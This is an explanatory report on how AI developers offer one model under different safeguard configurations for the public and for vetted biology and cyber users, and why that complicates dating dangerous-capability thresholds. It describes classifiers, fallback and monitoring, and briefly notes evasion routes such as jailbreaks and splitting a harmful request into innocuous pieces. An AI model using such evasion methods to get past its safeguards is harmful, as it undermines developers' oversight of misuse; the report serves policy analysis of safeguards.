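# AI models with relaxed safeguards for vetted users, and how to date a dangerous capability

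## Why one AI model is offered under several sets of safeguards

A large AI model is a trained network that uses a very long list of numbers, its weights, to turn a request into an answer. Its owner can sell the same model as several products that differ in what they will answer and who may use them. On 9 June 2026, the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for the smaller group, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same.

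OpenAI did something similar in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a product for approved life-science organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. Yet GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of a set of questions about biological risk, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. When OpenAI gave no credit for refusals, GPT-6 Astra got 63.3% of answers correct and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3%.

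Governments, forecasters and developers want to know when AI became able to seriously help someone build a weapon or attack critical computer systems. When one model is offered in several versions, that date may differ between them.

### What surrounds the underlying model

The underlying model is the trained network that several products share, even if their safeguards differ. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse. Some safeguards are part of the network and others are outside it, which greatly affects what a developer can switch off.

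Refusal training sits inside. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and the habit becomes part of the weights.

Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that read requests or answers and block or reroute those in a restricted area. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company builds them. Staff list the uses they prohibit, those they might permit even though they relate to the threat, and those that are plainly acceptable. They then generate artificial examples of each kind and train language models on them to block the harmful exchanges and let the permitted ones through. Anthropic says classifiers will inevitably flag some legitimate requests by mistake (false positives).

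When a classifier flags a request, the product can refuse it or pass it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. The *System Card* (2026), the report of test results that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, explains that the web and phone apps send a flagged request to the latest Claude Opus model and notify the user. Developers who connect to Fable 5 through the programming interface get a block by default, with a coded reason, and have to set up fallback themselves.

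Monitoring systems search stored conversations for misuse. They can be slower and more thorough than the live classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer, but they cannot stop an exchange that has already happened. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

Account checks determine which safeguards apply to a user. By May 2025 Anthropic had a procedure for exempting organisations from certain classifier actions after verifying that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. It kept monitoring these organisations and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on.

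A configuration is an underlying model together with its refusal training, filters, tools, monitoring and permitted users. One product name can cover more than one configuration. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to give Mythos 5 to security organisations with the cyber safeguards lifted, and to selected biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still in place. Each group would therefore be able to use the model for some work that was blocked for the other.

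Developers also keep a helpful-only version, without refusal training or filters, mainly for testing. It is easy to confuse with the version that vetted customers receive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the successors released that September, describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as having no safeguards and in others as having more permissive ones. The second description fits the testing better, because refusals lowered scores on several of the biology tests and Anthropic took those results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead.

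An outside test shows how one layer of safeguards can hide a weakness in another. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, using variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the outer classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening, while every variant with full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. A member of the public would have been refused both before and after the update, and so could not have known about the change.

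Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, puts the same point in a short formula. Let P be 1 if the provider refuses a request and 0 if it does not, and let D be 1 if a filter that somebody has added downstream steps in on a request that got through. Whether the user meets an intervention is then

I = P + (1 − P)D.

A customer can add interventions but cannot remove the developer's, so the overall intervention rate cannot fall below the developer's own. On a set of legitimate biology questions, that minimum was 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for two models from other companies. Mahato designed this part of the analysis after inspecting the data, so the percentages describe those questions and are not estimates of how often working biologists will encounter interventions. Whatever the rate, a customer who wants looser safeguards has to get them from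 the developer or find a way around the existing ones.

### The dual-use problem

The usual reason for relaxing safeguards for some users is that the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, and the text of a request often does not show which the user intends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the harmless-looking example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this to choose a target, but someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect might ask it in exactly the same words.

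A system that judges only the text can mistakenly refuse the vaccine researcher (an over-refusal, in Wybitul's terms) or answer the attacker (an under-refusal). Attackers can exploit under-refusal by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary ones, each of which the system answers. Asking users to explain themselves in the chat helps little, since anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory.

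Tests of biology assistants support this. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports significant refusal rates on routine research tasks and attributes them to wording. A model may refuse a task because it contains flagged keywords, yet miss a hazard hidden inside a protein structure file. Models that could reason about the biological details sometimes did find such hazards, so better reading of the material should reduce both errors. It would not settle the antibody question, where the only uncertainty is about the person asking.

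### Verified identity as the missing context

Wybitul proposes getting the context from sources the user cannot easily fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. With help from subject experts, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk, and assigns each a form of verification. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. As the model produces an answer, the system identifies its category and checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, the system can refuse and name the verification needed or, when the category is uncertain, let the model respond under closer logging and review the response before the user sees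 it.

Using verification to reduce over-refusals has almost no downside. The developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, so a legitimate user who declines is no worse off than before. This assumes that the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Wybitul asserts that developers can make them so, but does not test this. Using verification to reduce under-refusals has a larger downside, because people would have to pass a check to get knowledge that they can now get without one.

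To gauge that burden, Wybitul imagines a badly tuned system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. Based on a keyword search through the topics of a million conversations on Claude's free and lower-priced tiers, such a system would affect an estimated 0.85% of requests. For comparison, one set of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries. The estimate is a rough upper limit on the inconvenience to an average user. It is less informative about biologists, who would face the check far more often, and it excludes business customers, who presumably include many laboratories.

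Wybitul acknowledges other weaknesses. The framework is a proposal, and its methods of sorting answers into risk categories were untested for this purpose. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Tying real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and certificates that exist only in some countries would shut out honest researchers elsewhere. Better engineering also would not change the fact that a credential establishes who someone is and where they work but gives only indirect evidence of what they intend.

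*BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for biological refusals, recommends opening some restricted material to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and observes that no one has systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity. Developers have instead, in effect, adopted the principle one company at a time, each with its own rules. Anthropic was already granting exemptions in 2025, and both it and OpenAI have since set up programmes for approved biologists. If *BioSecBench-Refusal* is right that a consumer assistant and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard, then a sensible policy produces several configurations of one model, and they are likely to last.

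### Capability thresholds and crossing dates

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Each definition specifies an ability and a threat actor, the kind of person or group whose misuse the threshold is about.

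The crossing date is the day a capability threshold is said to have been reached. People use it to work out when stronger protections were due and whether they arrived late, and forecasters use it to check their predictions.

Developers rarely announce when a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to raise its protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. It launched Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. The date a developer raised protections is therefore a poor substitute for the date the model crossed the threshold, and may well be too early.

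Once the protections are in place, the developer has less reason to investigate whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that in such cases it may analyse this question in less detail because it is "less load-bearing" for its view of the risk. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a product, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence for dating the crossing. The evidence was also harder to interpret by then. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

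### Has the system crossed?

Suppose that the public version of a model refuses a set of dangerous questions, and the version used in a vetted laboratory, which has the same weights, answers them well enough to meet the threshold. Has the system crossed the threshold?

One position is that the threshold applies to the underlying model, regardless of which safeguards each version has. Anthropic broadly takes this approach. For the September 2026 release, it ran its chemical and biological tests on Mythos 5.1 and on helpful-only snapshots, reached one verdict for the underlying model, and then counted classifiers and access controls as reasons why the risk was low. A good argument for this approach is that a developer can change its filters overnight, users can find ways around them, and thieves who copy the weights leave the outer safeguards behind. Anthropic thought that a highly capable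 state, if it made a determined attempt, could have a significant chance of reaching the unsafeguarded biological abilities of Mythos 5. The drawback is that a model can cross the threshold while it is still on the developer's own machines and no outsider has used it.

The rival position is that only a configuration in someone's hands can do harm, so any claim that a model has crossed a danger threshold has to name the configuration and who has it. This position draws on *AI safety is not a model property*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a question about safety has no clear meaning until someone specifies the setting. Their example is a phishing email, which reads like any other message about a deadline because the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never processes. The essay also held that information on pathogens was readily available online and that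 the hard steps lay elsewhere. That part is now out of date, since Anthropic's testers found in 2026 that models could save even experts substantial time, but the argument about context does not depend on it. O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protective measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

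Much of this disagreement comes from the word "crossed", which can mean that a model has gained an ability or that it has become dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about safety, and they too wanted testers to track what the newest models would let an attacker do. Someone can accept everything they say about context and still hold that an ability is a property of the model's weights. The threshold definitions do not settle the matter because they include both what a model can do and whom it would help in the same sentence.

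The two positions can give different dates for the same capability. Suppose the underlying model of June 2026 had met a biological threshold. Under the first position, the crossing would date from the launch on 9 June at the latest, and possibly from earlier, when only the company had the model. Under the second, the crossing date for laboratories would be weeks later, when the first biologists received a version with the biological safeguards lifted, and the public version might have no crossing date.

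## Programs for life-science researchers

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users a version of a model with some safeguards lifted. How much a laboratory gains by joining depends on what the developer withholds from other users, and developers have changed that several times since 2025. An inventory of versions therefore has to list each restricted version with its public counterpart and give dates for both.

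### Anthropic's exemptions of 2025

Anthropic's May 2025 exemptions were narrow because its filter was narrow. The live classifiers on Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic built them to interrupt the long, repeated exchanges that could guide someone through a weapons project, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. It expected them to affect only a small part of ordinary traffic.

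Only organisations that already had a relationship with Anthropic could get an exemption, and each exemption had a defined scope. Trained refusals are separate from the filter, so the model might still refuse a vetted laboratory's request after the filter let it through.

Anthropic counted these exemptions towards meeting its own safety standard, which required criteria for deciding what access trusted users should have. It did not say how many organisations held an exemption. Even a few would matter for dating a dangerous capability, because exempted users and the public would have received much the same answers on most of biology but different answers on weapons-related material, which the threshold concerns.

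### OpenAI's programmes for its general models

OpenAI has described two schemes for biologists who want to use its general-purpose models. Under one, described in the help article *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved customers get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weaponisation or other acute risks. The usage policies still apply, and OpenAI says it monitors closely for abuse.

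The program is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they must request an application from their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their planned work. It gives no opening date or number of users. The article connects the program with the system card for OpenAI's agent product, which came out in July 2025, so the program probably began around then.

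The other scheme covers what OpenAI calls its mainline models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI's application form and contract, requires applicants to show who they are, which organisation they belong to and that their research fits its mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development and genomics to regulatory work and supervised teaching.

The contract allows a customer to use this access only for the purposes in its approved application. But a filter that OpenAI has relaxed for a vaccine project has no obvious way to detect when someone uses the same account for a different project. OpenAI therefore relies partly on customers to watch their own staff. Each customer must name a person to oversee access, and must report suspected misuse or unauthorised use within 24 hours. OpenAI can demand more documents, add conditions or end the access at its sole discretion.

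OpenAI does not say which filters it lifts for these customers, or whether it blocks the same weapons-related answers as in the Special Access Program. Two laboratories with "trusted access" to the same OpenAI model could have different configurations. Anyone who cites results from such a laboratory as evidence of a crossing needs to know which scheme the laboratory was in and, ideally, what the model still refused.

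### GPT-Rosalind and specialised models

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, the first of a series of models built for life scientists, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. OpenAI designed it to reason better in fields such as biochemistry and genomics. The company gave access to selected enterprise customers, naming Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among them, but did not say how many there were.

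OpenAI's application page, *Request access*, requires an institution to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as advancing medicine, improving public health or strengthening biodefence. The institution must also have controls against misuse by insiders and give access only to people with an approved need. The person who applies must pass a government ID check. In May 2026, OpenAI followed this preview with a separate offering, Rosalind Biodefense.

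A specialised model and a general model with its filters removed can both beat the public version on a biology test, but for different reasons. Removing filters reveals an ability that was already in the weights the public uses. Anyone might be able to reach it with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round the safeguards. Specialised training may create an ability that the public model lacks even with its filters removed. A specialised model crossing a threshold would therefore not show that the public model's weights had crossed it too.

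The GPT-Rosalind name now covers two kinds of model. OpenAI built the April model for biology, whereas October's GPT-Rosalind-6 is GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals. A graph of GPT-Rosalind scores from April to October would therefore mix the effects of specialised design, a newer general model and fewer refusals, so it could not show when any one underlying model gained an ability.

Some scientific products involve no special access. Claude Science is an Anthropic workbench for analysing literature, processing data and preparing manuscripts. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that it runs on existing Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which researchers can use without special permission. Its tools make it a separate configuration, and good tools may let a model accomplish more. But it belongs with the public versions in an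 inventory because Anthropic has not lifted any safeguards for it.

### Anthropic's programme for Mythos-class models

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought that a narrow biology filter was enough. It had become concerned about well-resourced groups using its models for highly risky research, and the models had become better at practical scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. These viruses are used to deliver gene therapies, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

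Anthropic therefore launched Claude Fable 5, the public version, with most biology and chemistry requests falling back to Claude Opus 4.8. This made an access programme much more valuable to biologists, because the wider filter now kept them from using Fable 5 for a large part of their ordinary work.

On launch day, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join such a programme "in the coming weeks". It would start by giving a small number of researchers from organisations doing fundamental and translational research access to the version without biology and chemistry safeguards.

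The announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in others. The inconsistency can make a statement such as "biologists had Mythos 5 in June" misleading, though it doesn't affect what the weights can do. The outside users who had Mythos 5 then were the security organisations, and Anthropic had not lifted the biological safeguards for them.

The programme took longer to open than Anthropic had suggested. The company suspended access to both models after the launch, then restored it, as HLTH reported on 3 July. Later that summer, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* said that life-science research tasks were still blocked in the company's most capable model and that an access programme would follow. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

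*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement, reported the first participants. Anthropic had enrolled them in partnership with the US government, in what it now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. It did not say how many there were or on what day they received access. Only US organisations could use the restricted model at that point, and Anthropic expected to open enrolment to other scientists soon.

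By then the programme offered Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model in the June plan. It is unclear whether any outside biologist ever used Mythos 5 through the programme. The first reported access for laboratories came nearly three months after the public launch, much later than "the coming weeks" would suggest. Dating laboratory access from the June announcement would give the wrong date and possibly the wrong model.

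In June Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards, but in September it wrote that participants would have safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities" and that all other safeguards would stay in place. It has also described the programme as giving access to Mythos and to Opus and Sonnet models under a refined and more permissive set of safeguards.

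Loosening a filter is quite different from removing it, particularly for the most dangerous requests. Anthropic has not said exactly which requests the looser safeguards still block. Testing the model with all its safeguards off would therefore show what the weights can do, but might overstate what the laboratories in the programme could get from it.

Anthropic's scientists were using Mythos 5 for biology before these programs began. The company reported in June that its protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets in one study had yielded strong candidates. The protein-design results it published later in the summer also came partly from Mythos models, at a time when the public could not use its most capable model for such work.

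These drug-design projects show that a developer's own staff may be the first laboratory users of a version with relaxed safeguards, though they do not show that the model had met a weapons threshold. A rule that dates a capability from "the first laboratory with access" has to specify whether the developer's laboratory counts. For Mythos 5, that choice would move the date by months.

### The public version as a moving baseline

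While biologists waited for the programme, Anthropic narrowed the filter on the public version. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while work on the classifier continued. Over the following weeks, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the rules for what to block. It then used the revised rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

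In Anthropic's tests, the update of 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and could help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model.

Anthropic justified the remaining restrictions with cases in which good and dangerous work overlap. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin by having the classifier block requests close to the dual-use area, even when they are very likely harmless.

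In August Anthropic used the 85% figure for biology-related fallbacks across its products, and in September for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither use meant that 85% of the blocked research had become available. A virologist might have noticed no improvement, even where a medical student would have noticed a great one.

A less obvious change, a newer fallback model, did affect the virologist. Flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched, but by August they went to Claude Opus 5. The public product could therefore give a better answer to a virology question even if the filter still flagged it, so an inventory has to record the fallback model as well as the filter.

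In September Anthropic also changed its monitoring, waiving its 30-day data retention for eligible enterprise customers of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The waiver was to last until a new system was ready that would keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leave any human review to the customer. Anthropic announced this for the public models, not for Mythos 5.1. Some customers of the public version may therefore have had less oversight by the developer than users of the laboratory version, although the public version has had stricter biology filters.

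The public versions of other companies' models have also changed while keeping the same names. SecureBio's *BioTIER* ran the same refusal test on four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Between the two runs, the share of restricted questions refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20, and stayed at about 95% for Claude Opus 4.8.

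The mechanism had changed at Google too. The share of Gemini's refusals that were blocks by the programming interface rose from none in May to almost all in July. This suggests that Google had put a filter around the model, which would explain how refusals could rise so much without a new model. Results on harmless biology questions changed by no more than about two percentage points for any of the four, so on this test the stricter version of Gemini was little worse for ordinary users.

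These figures cover single, direct questions in English, with no jailbreak attempts. They measure whether the model provided the requested information, not whether the answer was correct or useful to an attacker. But they show that the phrase "the public version of GPT-5.5" referred to two noticeably different configurations within a few weeks.

### What verified scientists should be able to ask

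The developers don't say in their descriptions how far a program for biologists should go. *BioTIER* gives a fairly precise answer, based on 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. They sorted the questions into three sets by how dangerous the subject is and how valuable it is to science.

The most restricted set, Catastrophe Avoidance, has 249 questions on subjects such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens and evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The next, Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern), has 149 questions, including detailed material on general virus engineering and measuring quantities of a pathogen. The remaining 144 questions, Related Biology, cover harmless subjects and, in general terms, risky ones.

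SecureBio's researchers would let everyone ask about Related Biology. They would open the dual-use material to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work, with the option of keeping restrictions on specific pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. They would remove the Catastrophe Avoidance material from training data and refuse it to everyone, including scientists, except for specialists who pass further vetting and check that the removal has worked.

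OpenAI's Special Access Program seems close to this division, since it permits more detail on dual-use subjects but still blocks weaponisation. Anthropic's June plan, taken literally, would have gone further and removed all the biology and chemistry safeguards. Its September wording is compatible with a limit like SecureBio's, but Anthropic has not said where the limit is.

Removing material from the training data would affect the dating of a dangerous capability much more than any access rule. A developer can lift a refusal for a customer or a test, but that can't reveal knowledge the weights don't contain. If removal worked completely, even the helpful-only version would lack the ability, and it would matter less which version a claim referred to. Complete removal is a large assumption, though. A capable model might find the missing material with a search tool or work it out from permitted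 pieces, as Wybitul's concern about dangerous knowledge made of harmless parts suggests.

Verified access also faces practical obstacles, because approved users may share their credentials and institutions differ in how well they supervise research. SecureBio's researchers acknowledge these problems. They recommend verified access but think it needs more work before developers can rely on it.

Public versions are also not always stricter than the version proposed for scientists, so a label such as "public" or "trusted" is a poor guide to what a configuration will answer on a particular subject. Most of the 52 models SecureBio tested answered every question on one Catastrophe Avoidance subject, which SecureBio does not name. The same subject accounted for 42–45% of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered. Some material that SecureBio would deny even to verified virologists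 was therefore available to anyone with an account.

### Biology configurations by safeguard

The table lists the main configurations, with the public versions of Fable for comparison. Unless stated otherwise, each date is when a developer announced or described the arrangement, and users may have received access on other days.

| Configuration | Developer | Permitted users | Biology safeguards | What stays on | Date |
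|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier exemptions | Anthropic | Vetted organisations with an existing relationship | Certain classifier actions lifted | Monitoring and usage policy; classifiers can return | May 2025 |
| Special Access Program | OpenAI | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detail on dual-use subjects | Blocks on weaponisation; monitoring | Probably mid-2025 |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI | Vetted organisations with approved uses | Not specified | Duty to report misuse within 24 hours; OpenAI can suspend access | Not stated |
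| GPT-Rosalind preview | OpenAI | Selected enterprise customers | Not specified; model built for biology | Access management and security controls | April 2026 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | OpenAI | Approved life-science organisations | Fewer refusals than GPT-6 Astra, same weights | Some refusals remain | October 2026 |
| Fable 5 at launch | Anthropic | General public | Most biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 4.8 | Cyber safeguards; 30-day data retention | June 2026 |
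| Fable 5 after the update | Anthropic | General public | Everyday biology and medicine allowed; dual-use requests go to Opus 5 | Cyber safeguards | August 2026 |
| Planned biology version of Mythos 5 | Anthropic | A small number of researchers | Biology and chemistry safeguards removed | Cyber safeguards; 30-day data retention | Announced June 2026; opening unconfirmed |
| Mythos 5.1 in the Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | First participants, in US organisations | Looser safeguards for professional research | All other safeguards | First participants reported September 2026 |

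## Programs for security teams, companies and governments

Someone who asks an AI model to find vulnerabilities in software (flaws an intruder could use) may need to fix them or may be planning an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company began vetting security specialists on 5 February 2026. Biologists face the same problem, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered more versions of their models to security teams than to laboratories. The two companies have also often kept a product's name while changing the model or safeguards behind it.

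### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched the programme together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing login details, and had added classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Both safeguards could also hinder legitimate work. Individuals who passed an identity check would face fewer restrictions, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme.

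On 14 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Ordinary members got existing models with safeguards that were less likely to interrupt dual-use work. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with further training. It refused legitimate security work less often and could do new things, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. As with the first GPT-Rosalind, a strong result from this model would not show that the public model's weights could do the same with the filters off.

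Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia among the organisations that had signed up, but did not say which tier each had joined. OpenAI had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

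OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) illustrates the differences between tiers with a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. OpenAI asked for a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The default GPT-5.5 product either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to use the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking the live address and tried it on the local test server.

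Trusted Access for GPT-5.5 worked mainly by reducing classifier refusals. OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems and methods of staying hidden in a network.

OpenAI said that the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not meant to be much more capable. In June, however, the company planned a limited release of the full version, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. A claim about "GPT-5.5-Cyber" may therefore need a date, because the "Cyber" label sometimes means a model that refuses less and sometimes one that OpenAI has also trained to do more.

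### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its wider cyber defence initiative, in May 2026, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Trusted Access for Cyber became Daybreak's system for deciding who could use which models. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers, Blue and Red.

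Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for work such as investigating intrusions, analysing malware and checking patches. At that time, these models included GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives them models with specialised cyber training for authorised vulnerability research and security testing. The first new model for Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to perform better at some cyber tasks and to refuse fewer of them.

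Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Blue as Sol without its "system-level cyber guardrails". That is accurate, but Blue keeps the model's trained refusals. On OpenAI's set of advanced cyber requests, Blue completed 2.0%, compared with 1.5% for the public version and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Trained refusals evidently accounted for nearly all the blocking of those requests. Blue may still be much more useful than the public version for incident response and other defensive work, which the system-level guardrails sometimes block by mistake.

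The model behind a tier name can also change. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue*, a page for software developers, described Blue as an alias that OpenAI can point at any model it chooses. The page listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the default. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* described a similar alias for GPT-5.6-Cyber. A test report that names only "Daybreak Blue" would also need to give the date or, better, the exact model version to identify the underlying model.

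Some customers get these models through another company. AWS's *Daybreak Red* gives 12 August as the launch date for GPT-5.6-Cyber on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' AI models. Access was still limited to eligible customers. OpenAI had warned in April that it might know less about users, their surroundings and the purpose of their requests on third-party platforms. Monitoring of the same model could therefore depend on where the customer bought it.

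### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for organisations, permits only legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own staff. Approval covers only the organisation's account, its access keys and the users OpenAI has approved. The customer is responsible for everything done with this access and must report suspected unauthorised use immediately.

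OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt.

These terms give customers strong reasons to follow the rules, but they do not change what the model can do. A penetration test, a simulated break-in that the system's owner has authorised, can involve the same commands as a real attack. A contract that forbids unauthorised testing is therefore poor evidence that the model would refuse to help with it.

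Customers may not share or resell access without OpenAI's written consent. In its June guidance, OpenAI also told organisations to keep a separate workspace for internal security work and not to use it for products that serve the public. Otherwise, people OpenAI hasn't vetted could use a model with looser safeguards through a customer's app.

As an exception, OpenAI lets some security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products, under a partner programme that ITPro reported in June. Only the partner has direct access to the model, but its customers get some of the defensive benefit without being approved users. How much of the model's ability these customers can use depends on the product, so the inventory should list them separately from both the public and the vetted partners.

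Letting the developer store conversations is another condition of access. Some businesses use zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their requests or the model's answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the use of its more permissive models with zero data retention, and by June Trusted Access did not include it by default, according to the company's guidance. Trusted Access and zero data retention are approved separately, so a customer can have looser refusals with full monitoring, or ordinary refusals with few stored records of what anyone asked.

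### The versions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a cyber threshold called Critical. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that GPT-6 Astra had met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had given this rating.

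The public version of Astra does much less than that definition might suggest. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch it was limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review, and that OpenAI blocked exploit creation. A small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue later. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities.

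Organisations with early access to Astra did not necessarily have this version. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that some Daybreak organisations would get Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. Some of these organisations may have been alpha testers, but Daybreak membership alone did not give them the fullest cyber access. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) names the testers or gives their number.

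Members of the public do not all get the same configuration either. Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk. OpenAI also monitors the model's tool use for unauthorised actions. If this monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for a developer using the programming interface, the task stops. Two people with ordinary accounts could therefore report different results from the same model on the same day.

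Once Astra reaches Daybreak Blue, the tier will include both Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated one level lower, at High. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model in Red, as High, so the tier with the fewest refusals may not contain the most capable model.

### Project Glasswing and the split between Fable and Mythos

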